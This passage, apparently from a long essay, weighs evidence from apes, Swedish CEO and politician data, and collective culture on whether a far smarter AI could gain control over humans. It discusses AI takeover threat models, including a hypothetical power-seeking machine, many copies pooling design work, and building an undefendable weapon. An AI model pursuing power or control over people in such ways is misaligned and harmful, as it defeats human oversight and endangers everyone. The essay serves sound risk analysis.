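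The system in the test case also has the skills in the table, such as following a pointing finger, because it deals with people as well as an experienced professional does. The experiment counts against the claim that humans rule the planet because they are good at physics. But none of its tasks involved changing anyone's mind, so it can't show how much a system would gain from being more persuasive than the best humans.

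Herrmann and colleagues mention another reading of their data, that humans may be distinctive in understanding hidden causes of every kind, including the beliefs and intentions that make other people act. The children did beat the apes at three of the four causality tasks, such as telling from a noise which cup held the reward. If the same ability is used to understand both objects and people, a mind that is brilliant at finding hidden causes in chemistry should be good at finding them in people. The test case would then be harder to imagine, because it would be odd for such a mind to stop at the level of a skilled negotiator.

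Social skill alone doesn't bring power either. In studies that Herrmann and colleagues cite, domestic dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. Dogs benefit from their social skill, since people feed and house many of them, but people also decide how many dogs there are and what they look like.

### A general factor in animals

Biologists still argue about whether animals have anything like the g factor. Within a species, this would mean that a mouse that learns one maze quickly also tends to do well at unrelated tasks. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik reviewed the evidence in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017) and found recent studies of rodents and primates consistent with a general factor. They also warned that a statistical factor isn't yet proof of general intelligence, and proposed further tests, especially for primates. They see general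 intelligence as compatible with social learning, and favour a version of the cultural explanation in which young animals build up their abilities with a lot of input from others.

The journal printed their article with replies from other researchers. In one, the cognitive scientist Franck Ramus denied that there was a single thing for an evolutionary account to explain. He argued that general intelligence emerges from many separate abilities, each of which was useful in its own right. His disagreement with the article resembles the one between Alexander and Hanson over whether a machine's abilities improve together or one by one.

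A general factor within a species is weak evidence about differences between species. People with long legs usually have long arms, but a gibbon has short legs and very long arms, which nobody could have predicted from measurements of people. Minds may differ in the same way. Some birds that store food have exceptional memories for where they put it, and homing pigeons are exceptional navigators, but neither is good at everything. Herrmann and colleagues also found that the human advantage over chimpanzees was very uneven. A g factor in animals would therefore predict a machine's profile of abilities no better than the human one does.

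### Two tasks at which chimpanzees matched or beat people

Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University, became famous for a memory test. Five numerals appeared at random places on a touch screen and turned into white squares after a fraction of a second, and the player had to touch the squares in numerical order. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) compared Ayumu and his mother with nine university students. When the numerals stayed on screen for only 210 milliseconds, too short a time to look around the display, the students did much worse than at 650 milliseconds. Ayumu did about equally well at both speeds, got roughly 79 percent correct at the faster one, and beat all nine students. His mother did worse than the average student.

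But Ayumu had practised a great deal, and the students hadn't practised at all. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, let two people practise, and they matched him. Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two students on 15,000 trials with the slower display. By the end the students got 98 and 100 percent right, and they also beat Ayumu at the fast speed, although they had hardly practised it. A review by Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, estimates that chimpanzees can hold about two items in working memory, about the same as children of four or five, and that adult humans can hold about seven. So Ayumu's lead probably came from practice. Tests that compare a heavily trained machine with people who have just read the instructions can mislead in the same way.

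The second task is closer to the test case because it involves an opponent. *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments in which two players each pressed a left or a right button. The player called the Matcher won if both had pressed the same side. Otherwise the other player, the Mismatcher, won.

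Game theory predicts how often two perfect players would press each button. Suppose a match on the left earns the Matcher three pieces of apple and a match on the right earns one, while the Mismatcher gets the same reward for any win. If the Mismatcher presses each side half the time, the Matcher can expect 1.5 pieces per round from the left and 0.5 from the right, and will always press left. The Mismatcher can then win every round by pressing right. Neither player has a reason to change only when:

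- the Mismatcher presses right three quarters of the time, so that the Matcher expects the same from the left (1/4 × 3 = 3/4) as from the right (3/4 × 1 = 3/4)
- the Matcher presses each side half the time, so that the Mismatcher has nothing to exploit

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Strangely, changing the Matcher's rewards changes what the Mismatcher should do but not what the Matcher should do.

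Chimpanzees came close to the equilibrium. Across three versions of the game, a perfect Mismatcher would press right 50, 75 and 80 percent of the time, and the chimpanzees pressed it 50, 73 and 79 percent of the time. Martin and colleagues also had two groups of people play one of the versions, without telling them their opponents' rewards or letting them talk. On average, the people were 13 percentage points away from the equilibrium, compared with 2 for the chimpanzees.

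The chimpanzees played against their own mothers or children, while the people played against strangers. The chimpanzees also played many more rounds, though their lead remained when Martin and colleagues compared only the first 400. They tentatively suggest that humans lost some skill at tracking an opponent's moves as their brains made room for language. If so, the experiment prevented people from using the language ability they had gained in exchange.

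The chimpanzees also never beat a human, because each species played only against its own kind. Playing the equilibrium strategy protects a player from exploitation but doesn't guarantee winning. In the simplest version of the game, a player who uses it wins half the rounds whatever the opponent does.

Even if chimpanzees are better at this game, they played it in a booth that humans had built, for food that humans supplied, and humans decided when they could stop. Humans did not have to beat them at the game to put them there. An animal can outperform humans at a strategic game and still have no power over them, because this kind of game gives both players the same two buttons, while the sides in a real conflict have different options. Humans control chimpanzees completely without a clear advantage in this sort of contest, and a machine might not need one to control humans. Its inability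 to out-persuade or out-plan individual humans should therefore not be very reassuring.

The comparison has a weakness. A round of the game takes about a second, but people plan far better than chimpanzees over months or years. In the test case, the humans can plan as far ahead as the machine.

### Learning what nobody could invent alone

People get much of their power from cumulative culture, which is knowledge and technique built up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. Researchers have long asked why other animals have so little of it. In 2012, Lewis Dean, Rachel Kendal and colleagues gave a puzzle box to groups of preschool children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. Longer sequences of actions released better rewards, so a group could start with an easy solution and build on it, according to *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture*, a review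 of such methods. Another review, *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, reports that the more advanced solutions spread among the children but not among the chimpanzees or monkeys. The children taught and imitated one another and shared their rewards, and the researchers saw nothing comparable in the other two species.

Two experiments published in March 2024 challenged the view, held by many researchers, that only humans could learn from others a skill that they could not work out alone. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave two groups of chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia a machine that dispensed peanuts. To get them, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. None of the 66 chimpanzees managed this in three months,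 although each group once got peanuts by breaking off the lid. The researchers then trained one female in each group. Another 14 chimpanzees later learned to do it, and all of them had watched a successful chimpanzee at least nine times. Watching was not always enough, since one chimpanzee, Renate, watched 406 times and never got a peanut that way.

In the other experiment, described in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a box in which a bumblebee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red tab and reach sugar water. Pushing the blue tab earned no reward. No untrained bee opened the box in 12 days, or in 24 days in one colony. The researchers could train demonstrator bees only by putting a temporary reward under the blue tab. Yet 5 of 15 bees that foraged alongside a demonstrator learned both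 steps without that extra reward, though only two of the five opened the box often enough to count as proficient.

In both experiments, human trainers introduced the skill. Animals passed it on, but no later animal improved it, whereas cumulative culture requires improvements that build on earlier ones. Chimpanzees seem to be bad at adopting improvements. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, an experiment with another puzzle box, most chimpanzees kept using a laborious method they knew after watching a better one, and switched only when the old method became much worse. *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (Davis, Rawlings and colleagues, 2022) studied 167 children aged three to five. By contrast, most of the children who had first learned an inefficient method switched to the better one they saw.

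The difference between humans and other animals may therefore be one of degree, though its consequences are enormous. People sometimes argue that because a small change in the brain turned apes into humans, a small step beyond human level could produce an AI unimaginably more capable than us. Grace replies that the small change may have included abilities that help with communication. If so, it mattered so much because it let humans pool what they knew, and a machine that can already read what humans have written wouldn't get the same jump from a similar improvement.

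### Elephants, gnats and people

Grace also questions whether greater intelligence normally brings control. If it reliably did, we would expect each species to dominate the one just below it in intelligence. Instead, species of all levels of intelligence live side by side, and elephants do not rule gnats. She adds that elephants have no obvious advantage over gnats in controlling their environment. This is a slight overstatement, since elephants knock down trees and dig for water, but they don't do so at the gnats' expense.

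A natural reply is that humans decide the fate of most large animals. Whether wild elephants still exist in a hundred years depends on park boundaries, the ivory trade and how much land people want for farming, and elephants have no say in these things. Bostrom had this relationship in mind when he wrote about gorillas. The gorillas' position is no less worrying because elephants leave gnats alone.

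Both observations can be true if intelligence brings control only once it produces technology that improves from one generation to the next. Neither elephants nor gnats have reached that threshold, while the system in the test case is well past it, as humans are. Even with such technology, humans have only partial control over other animals. People have tried hard to get rid of rats and mosquitoes, with limited success, because these animals are small, breed fast and can live almost anywhere. Large animals that breed slowly and need a lot of land have fared worst, and humans are more like them than like mosquitoes.

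Humans also gained control of elephants without persuading them, by using rifles, fences and ploughs. The humans did have to persuade one another, for example about where a fence should go and who would pay for it. A machine's ability to persuade its opponents may therefore matter less than whether it has others to work with, whether people or copies of itself. But elephants had no rifles and couldn't understand human plans, so people would be far better placed against the system in the test case, at least at first.

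Only one species has become dominant, so it is hard to tell which of its traits mattered most. Human ancestors developed larger brains, more skilful hands, language and culture over the same few million years, and each probably helped the others develop. Read and colleagues link the growing complexity of stone tools to growing working memory, whereas Herrmann and colleagues emphasize social skills, which they think had probably not yet developed in *Homo erectus* one to two million years ago. A species with human language or human hands, but not both, would help to separate these explanations, though none exists.

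## Evidence from individual people

Millions of people have taken an intelligence test and gone on to have careers, so they provide far more cases to study than the single example of one species dominating the planet. If ability brings power, the people who scored highest should have ended up with more money, better jobs or higher office. On average they have, though the advantage is smaller than many people expect. It is harder to decide whether this is evidence about a machine far outside the human range.

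### How closely success follows test scores

Strenze (2007), in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, pooled the results of longitudinal studies, which test people when they are young and follow up years later. Because the test comes first, a good job at 40 can't be the cause of a high score at 15. The correlation between test scores and education was 0.56, in samples totaling more than 80,000 people. It was 0.43 for occupational status and 0.20 for income. Strenze concluded that intelligence predicts success well, but not overwhelmingly better than school grades or parents' social position.

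To see what a correlation of 0.2 means, suppose that ability and income both follow bell curves. A person's expected income, counted in standard deviations from the average, is the correlation multiplied by the person's ability, counted the same way. For someone three standard deviations above average in ability, which is an IQ of 145:

expected income = 0.2 × 3 = 0.6

A person with an IQ of 145 can expect an income 0.6 standard deviations above average, higher than that of about 73 percent of people. Their chance of being among the top 2.3 percent of earners is about 7.6 percent, more than three times the average person's. Ability accounts for 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4 percent, of the variation in income. The other 96 percent is associated with other factors, such as choice of trade, health, family and luck.

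The calculation also works in reverse. People whose income is three standard deviations above the mean will, on average, be only 0.6 standard deviations above the mean in ability, which is an IQ of 109. The richest people will therefore mostly not be the most intelligent, even if intelligence helps everyone who has it.

The correlation between intelligence and leadership is similar. Judge, Colbert and Ilies pooled 151 samples in 2004 and found a correlation of 0.21. It rose to 0.27 when they corrected for range restriction, which weakens a correlation when the people sampled are much alike, as professional basketball players are in height. Even the higher figure was well below what earlier researchers had believed.

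Wealth may be a better measure of power than income. Jay Zagorsky (2007) studied about 7,400 Americans in their forties and estimated that, other things being equal, each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year. But he found no statistically detectable relationship between IQ and wealth after accounting for other factors.

### Chief executives and politicians

Population averages are a poor guide to people at the top, because there are so few of them. Sweden is a good place to look for them, since for decades its military tested nearly every man at about age 18. The men took a written test of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist also interviewed them and rated qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility, which economists call "noncognitive ability".

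Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, matched these records for 1.3 million men with company registers. About 26,000 of the men ran a company between 2004 and 2010. Some ran large companies, with assets of more than 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion). The median head of a large company had scored higher than 83 percent of the population on the written test and 92 percent in the interview. He was taller than 74 percent and earned more than 99.9 percent. Fewer than one in five of these large-company heads were in the top 5 percent for cognitive ability.

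Adams and colleagues also estimated how much each trait counts towards becoming a chief executive. Noncognitive ability had a weight of 58 percent, cognitive ability 31 percent and height 12 percent. By their calculation, an extra centimetre of height counted the same as 0.9 IQ points. Cognitive ability thus counted about two and a half times as much as height for Swedish chief executives, contrary to Patel's suggestion that extreme power may go with height even more than with the ability to manipulate abstract concepts. Patel had heads of state in mind, though, and there are too few of them to test this.

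The three traits together explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that chief executives of large companies received. These men earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and still 9.7 times as much after Adams and colleagues adjusted for the traits. The traits explained even less of the differences in how the men ran their companies.

Politicians are also cleverer than average. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same military tests, so its results on intelligence cover only men. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the population and members of parliament 0.84, equivalent to IQs of about 110 and 113. Elected candidates scored higher than unelected ones. Family background can only partly explain the politicians' higher scores, because the gap between elected politicians and their own brothers was 70 percent as large as the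 gap between politicians and the population.

But doctors, rather than members of parliament, had the highest intelligence scores, followed by academic economists and political scientists. These academics had among the lowest leadership scores of the professions that Dal Bó and colleagues compared. They are perhaps the closest human parallel to the test case, since they are very good at analysis, unremarkable at leading people, and rarely in charge of much. The parallel is loose, because the system in the test case is better with people than these academics are and much further ahead in science.

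### Does ability stop mattering at the top?

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the cognitive test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their later earnings. Ability rose with income up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above average. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. The pattern for occupational prestige was similar but weaker. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige between occupations such as doctor, judge and member of parliament were unrelated to differences in ability.

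Luck could produce such a plateau even if ability always helps. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model by Denrell and Liu in which an early success makes later successes more likely. Very able people succeed often, but they are rare, and luck can't improve their results by much. Moderately able people are common, and a few of them get lucky enough to overtake the very able.

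In a made-up example, 1,000 fairly able people each have a 2 percent chance of making a fortune, and 20 brilliant people each have a 10 percent chance. On average, 20 of the fairly able people and 2 of the brilliant ones will get rich. Ten out of eleven rich people therefore aren't brilliant, even though brilliance makes a person five times as likely to get rich.

The plateau may be peculiar to Sweden, or to its records. Terviö (2023) repeated the analysis in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* with more than 300,000 Finnish men who had taken similar tests. The results for the two countries looked almost identical below the top tenth of earners. Within the top tenth, ability in Finland kept rising with earnings, and rose faster towards the top. The average man in the top 1 percent of earners had scored at the 80th percentile, 12 percentiles higher than men at the bottom of the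 top tenth.

So far the plateau has been found in one country, and it doesn't appear in the nearest comparable one. Terviö cannot explain the difference, and he calls his note a very preliminary first draft. Rich people in the two countries may report their income differently, as wages or as profits from capital. The Finnish records also replace the highest wages with a single typical figure, so they can't show what happens among the very richest.

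Psychologists have had a similar dispute about leadership. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) gave an intelligence test to 379 middle managers in multinational companies and asked people who worked with them to rate how they led. Ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. This fitted Simonton's theory that a leader does best when somewhat cleverer than the group, because followers have trouble understanding someone much cleverer than they are.

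Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) used four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain to test whether greater cognitive ability stops helping above some level. They found no such level for outcomes in education, work, health and social life. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line to the relationship between ability and outcomes explained, on average, only an extra 0.1 percent of the variation in outcomes.

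Both findings could be right, since a manager can irritate colleagues and still do well in life. But Brown and colleagues had a far larger and more representative sample, so their result is better evidence on whether more ability keeps helping. The study of managers is more relevant to persuasion. If very clever managers are unpopular because they explain things badly, a machine might avoid the problem by using simpler language, but that might not work if people distrust anyone much cleverer than themselves.

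### What the sceptics infer

Grace concludes that cognitive ability doesn't seem to be a large factor in human success. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, close to what Zagorsky's estimates imply. Elected representatives are only somewhat smarter than other people. Mensa, a club for people who score in the top 2 percent on an intelligence test, isn't a major force in the world. Grace also notes that many people who become famous through mental ability, such as comedians and songwriters, get there by displaying it to an audience. Engineers use theirs to make decisions, and fewer of them become very rich or famous. She concedes that this may only be because a few performers take most of the rewards in entertainment.

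Patel says that "the physicists are not running the world." Angela Merkel, who trained as a physicist and governed Germany for sixteen years, is one exception, but she rose to power by being very good at politics.

Mensa provides almost no evidence, because people join it to socialize and do puzzles, and clever people who want power join a political party or a business instead. The comparison with elected representatives is better evidence, but Grace understates the difference when she calls it a slightly shifted curve. The shift is 0.84 standard deviations, which is fairly large. If the scores of Swedish members of parliament are as spread out as everyone else's, about 12 percent of them have an IQ above 130, compared with 2.3 percent of the population.

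The remark about physicists concerns how clever powerful people are. For AI risk, the more important question is how much power an extremely clever agent could expect to get, and the two questions had very different answers in the example of the fortunes. A reader of Patel's post made a related point by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Such a person probably couldn't, but presidents aren't the cleverest people in the country either. A trait can be necessary for power without being enough to get it, as Adams and colleagues also concluded about the traits of chief executives.

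Still, the sceptics are right that much cleverer people have, on average, only a moderate advantage over others and come nowhere near controlling them. Those who expect more from machines have three main replies.

### The narrow range of human ability

One reply is that people are too similar for intelligence to show its full effect. The mathematics behind it is the same as in range restriction. With a correlation of 0.2, ability contributes 0.04 to the variation in income and everything else contributes 0.96. Now imagine a population whose abilities are ten times as spread out, while the other influences stay as they are. Ability then contributes (0.2 × 10)² = 4, and its share of the total is:

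4 / (4 + 0.96) = 0.81

If the correlation between ability and results among people is 0.2, ability accounts for 4 percent of the variation in results. If people's ability varied ten times as widely, with each extra point worth the same and other influences unchanged, ability would account for about 81 percent and the correlation would be about 0.9. A low correlation among people is therefore compatible with a very large advantage for a mind that is far enough ahead.

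The calculation depends on two assumptions that nobody has tested. The first is that the relationship stays linear far beyond the most intelligent person. The second is that "ten times as spread out" means something for machines, although IQ only ranks people relative to each other. Range restriction also doesn't explain the weak relationship among humans. The Swedish tests covered nearly all men, from the least able to the most able, and the link with income and holding office was still modest.

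Yudkowsky has long argued that the range of human intelligence is tiny. In a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*, he contrasted two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the village idiot to Einstein. On a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, he argued, the village idiot and Einstein are nearly at the same point, and there is a lot of room above both.

Grace uses chess to argue that the human range isn't narrow. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results, and a player rated 400 points higher can expect about 91 percent of the points in a match. By Grace's estimate, about 2,000 rating points separate the best human players from the worst, and somewhere between 400 and 2,800 separate amateur play from random moves. The second estimate comes from guesses on an internet forum. By these estimates, the human range covers between about two fifths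 and five sixths of the distance from random moves to the world champion. Computers also took decades to cross that range. By Grace's account, they reached amateur level in the 1950s and didn't beat the world champion until 1997.

This is good evidence that Yudkowsky's picture of the distance between people is wrong for chess. It leaves open how much better than the best people a player could be. Chess programs kept improving after 1997, and no champion now has a realistic chance against the best of them. So the human range can be wide and still end far below what is possible.

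Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2025 with a story, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. Its main character, Mr. Humman, is a small-town chess player who considers himself top-tier and can't take seriously the idea that others are far better. The story makes fun of people who think the same way about intelligence. One reader objected that hardly anyone influential holds the position it attacks. In their experience, Yudkowsky's informed critics accept that machines can become very clever, and argue instead about, for example, how fast AI research will speed up and whether particular kinds of training lead systems to seek power.

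The objection seems fair. Patel and Ball, the former White House adviser, doubt that cleverness would give a machine control, but neither denies that a machine could be far cleverer than people. Mr. Humman's mistake is about how far ability can rise above the human level, and someone could avoid it and still agree with Patel and Ball. The story is also less relevant to the test case, because the machine there is already assumed to be far better than everyone at science.

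### People want different things

Another reply is that many clever people have little power because they never tried to get it. If a mathematician turns down a job as head of department to keep proving theorems, that isn't evidence that mathematicians would fail at running departments. Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and his co-authors think many of the cleverest people may not want to be chief executives, because the pressure and uncertainty aren't worth the money.

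The available data supports the reply only in part. Adams and colleagues looked at men who had a better combination of traits than the median head of a large company. A third of them, about 18,000 men, were managers, so they had at least chosen the right kind of career. Of these, 3,610 ran smaller companies. For every man who ran a large company, there were more than 100 managers with such traits who didn't. Adams and colleagues conclude that preferences alone can't explain why some talented people never become chief executives.

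But these figures also imply that only about 150 men held such jobs during the seven years. When 18,000 well-qualified people want 150 jobs, nearly all of them will be disappointed, however much ability counts. Small differences in luck or connections will decide between candidates who are otherwise about equal. A machine far ahead of every other candidate would not depend on such differences, though it might have trouble becoming a candidate.

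A machine's goals depend on how its developers train it. A system that sought power could pursue it without the family, hobbies or need for sleep that distract people. These distractions are one reason clever people have less power than they might. Nobody knows how much difference removing them would make, because researchers have not measured how hard the men in the military records tried to gain power.

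### Small gaps and large gaps

The last reply is that small and large advantages may have quite different effects. In chess, a player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent can expect about 64 percent of the total score, an edge that is hard to tell from luck in a single game. With a 400-point advantage the expected share is 91 percent, and with 800 points it is 99 percent. Someone who had only seen games between nearly equal players might conclude that skill matters little in chess.

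If contests for money and office work like chess, studies of people could badly underestimate what a far superior mind would achieve. Nobody has shown that they do, and unlike those contests, chess has no hidden information and starts both sides with the same pieces. Grace says she knows of no theoretical reason to expect greater intelligence to outweigh other advantages, such as money and allies, over time. The best support in the data is indirect. Terviö's Finnish results get steeper towards the top, but the men there are only moderately above average, so the results are far from showing what would happen to someone ten times as far above average.

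Even if the reply is correct, it may not apply to the test case, whose large advantage is in science and engineering. The test case is only as good as people at persuading and planning, so going by the chess figures, those contests would be even. It would need to use its technical lead in some other way, such as making money from an invention or building a weapon that nobody can defend against.

The chance of becoming an inventor does seem to rise steeply with technical ability. Terviö cites a Finnish study which found that about 7 percent of men with the highest score in spatial reasoning became inventors, compared with less than 1 percent of those who scored below the median. But inventing something and profiting from it are different skills. Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. Britain gained far more from the engine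 than Trevithick did, which fits the economist Garett Jones's view that intelligence matters more for nations than for individuals.

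## Evidence from groups: cultures, firms and many AI copies

Britain grew rich on steam because many people, most of whom never met inventors such as Richard Trevithick, built, copied and improved engines. If human power usually comes from groups in this way, comparing the AI in the test case with individual people may reveal little about how it would fare against humanity, or about what a thousand copies of it could do together.

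### Alice and Bob

Grace doubts that individual cleverness explains why humans triumphed over other species. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Intelligence produced most of what Bob enjoys, but hardly any of that intelligence was his own. It came from Alice and the people who lived between her time and his, whose small discoveries accumulated because they shared them. Bob can also use banks and instant messaging to coordinate with strangers, while Alice had an occasional meeting of tribes.

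On this account, an AI as smart as a person, with no society to draw on, would achieve about as much as Alice did. A machine twice as clever as anyone alive would not get technology twice as good, because each individual contributes almost nothing to the total. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which took a hundred thousand people several years even though one of them was John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his almost mythical intelligence. Someone who expects a slightly superhuman AI to invent better weapons by itself is therefore off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

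The system in the test case is much more than slightly superhuman at laboratory work. If its afternoon's work would take a laboratory of twenty people ten years, the afternoon equals 200 person-years. The Manhattan Project took roughly 300,000 person-years, so a single copy would need 1,500 afternoons, or about four years, and a thousand copies would need less than two afternoons. But most of the project's hundred thousand people were building and running factories, and even a brilliant design still has to be built. The arithmetic therefore weakens Grace's argument as it applies to design work, but not as it applies to other work.

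Grace also concedes that AI systems might be in a better position to compete with humans than the usual story about individual intelligence suggests. Her best guess is that they will easily beat people at extracting information from humanity's stockpile and at coordinating with one another. But she notes that some knowledge isn't on the internet, because people pick it up by copying habits or inherit it in objects. A factory's owner, for example, benefits from its builders' thinking even if nobody wrote it down. She adds that people may refuse to give AI systems things like a job, a bank account or legal rights, which let Bob use what his society knows.

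### Explorers who starved where others lived well

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has collected cases of people who had to manage without the right culture, which *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) calls "the lost European explorer experiment". In 1846 ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two ships off King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. Franklin had a hand-picked crew, a large library and food for three years. The Netsilik Inuit had lived in the area for almost a millennium, and their name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". Franklin's men had two years to work out how to hunt seals and make warm clothes, but they all died.

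Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903–1904. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he became the first person to sail the whole Northwest Passage. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills*, the Australian explorers Burke and Wills got beri-beri after eating raw nardoo, a plant that destroys vitamin B1 unless it is prepared properly. The Yandruwandha people knew how to prepare it. Both explorers died, but their companion John King survived by living with the Yandruwandha.

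Whole societies can lose knowledge too. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of the older Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland. Boyd and colleagues write that the survivors were left without kayaks, fish spears or bows. They remembered these things but couldn't make them, and their numbers fell. About forty years later, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population grew again.

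These cases prove slightly less than Boyd and colleagues want. Franklin's men had scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning, and there were more than a hundred of them on an island where the Inuit hunted in small groups. They might have starved even with the right harpoons. Still, the kayaks make it hard to believe that reasoning alone would have been enough.

An AI that has read most of what people have written is better off than Franklin, since it could look up local techniques such as how to prepare nardoo. To learn what nobody has written down, it would have to get people to teach it, as Amundsen did. That takes some social skill, though Amundsen evidently managed without being more persuasive than everyone else.

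### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that even inventions don't need geniuses. They compare people in a society to neurons in a brain, and think most new ideas come from luck, combining old ideas, or small improvements. Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber when he accidentally touched some to a hot stove, though he recognised what he had found because he already knew the rubber industry's problems. Darwin and Wallace had both read Malthus before they independently thought of natural selection. At least 22 people invented incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan. Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that these are examples and that nobody has done a systematic count.

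A model that Henrich published in 2004 shows why the size of a group should matter. In each generation, N learners try to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Copying is hard, so a typical learner falls short by some amount, α. But results vary, with a spread of β, and now and then a learner does better than the teacher through luck or experiment. That learner becomes the next teacher. With the lopsided curve that Henrich used for the results, the best person's skill changes on average by this much per generation:

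change = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

Here ln N is the natural logarithm of the number of learners. Suppose α is 5 and β is 1. In a group of 20, the change is −5 + 0.577 + 3.0 = −1.4, so the skill decays. In a group of 1,000, it is −5 + 0.577 + 6.9 = 2.5, so the skill improves. The break-even point is about 83 people. If better teaching cuts α to 2.5, the break-even point falls to about seven. A population that shrinks below its break-even point would lose its hardest skills, which could partly explain what happened to the Polar Inuit.

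In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the idea with 366 male students, divided into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, each student watched a video about making an arrowhead or a fishing net, then drew one on a computer, which scored the design. After each of 15 rounds, the students saw their teammates' designs and scores. Most started with something worse than the tool in the video, but the groups of 8 and 16 finished with tools at least as good as the video's. The groups of 16 did about as well as the groups of 8, so the benefit may level off. In a second experiment that year, which Nature reported alongside this one, larger groups were also better at keeping and improving what they knew.

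Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed Derex's data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, answered that Andersson and Read were disputing only one of several effects, the survival of the more complex tool. Another experiment, *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, clearly contradicted the idea that larger groups help culture improve. Volunteers made paper planes after seeing the planes of one, two or four earlier participants. Those who saw more planes had better ones to copy, yet flight distances improved over successive generations only for those who saw one. The others may have had too much to keep in mind.

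Evidence from real societies is mixed as well. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues found that among 40 farming and herding peoples, larger populations had more tools and more complex ones (*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, 2013). Earlier tests had given conflicting results, and Andersson and Read say the evidence from hunter-gatherer societies counts against an effect of population size.

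Part of the answer may be that size helps only in groups with the right connections. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015), people and simple learning programs built virtual objects together. Individual reasoning mattered a lot, but groups made more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time. Large groups did best when they were only partly connected. Muthukrishna and Henrich suggest this is because people who can all see each other copy the same leader, and the group runs out of different ideas.

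### Do groups have an intelligence of their own?

Psychologists have compared groups with individuals for about a century. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016) lists several of these studies, and groups did better in most of them. In 1932 Marjorie Shaw gave logic problems to individuals and to groups of four. The groups solved far more, apparently because members caught one another's mistakes. But when Taylor and Faust had people play a version of Twenty Questions in 1952, groups of four did no better than pairs. McHaney and colleagues found in 2015 that groups with a history of working together were better at spotting deception than newly formed ones, so a system that could fool one official might be less able to fool her whole department.

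In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues tested whether groups have something like the g factor. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave them tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and dividing scarce resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for more than 40 percent of the differences in performance. This factor correlated at only 0.15 with the average intelligence of a group's members and at 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and if no one person did most of the talking.

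Other psychologists dispute this finding, which would mean that ordinary people can form a brilliant group. In *Smart groups of smart people* (2017), Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tried to repeat the result with 312 people and found that individual IQ explained about 80 percent of the differences between groups, while turn-taking made no detectable difference. That year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the earlier data and argued that the correlations between tasks were too weak to support a general factor.

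Christoph Riedl and colleagues replied with *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), which covered 22 studies and 1,356 groups, far more data than the critics had. They found the factor again, and the way a group worked together predicted it better than the members' skill did. Woolley is a co-author, so this isn't an independent check, and all the groups were small. Groups probably do differ in how well they combine their members' abilities, but it is less clear how much that matters compared with the abilities themselves.

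A nation's average test score is much more closely linked to its prosperity than a person's score is to their income. In *Hive Mind* (2015), Garett Jones argues that this is because a person's intelligence also benefits others, since clever neighbours save more, cooperate more and vote for better policies. In a 2008 study, he pooled experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every 100 points on their university's average score in the SAT, the American admissions test.

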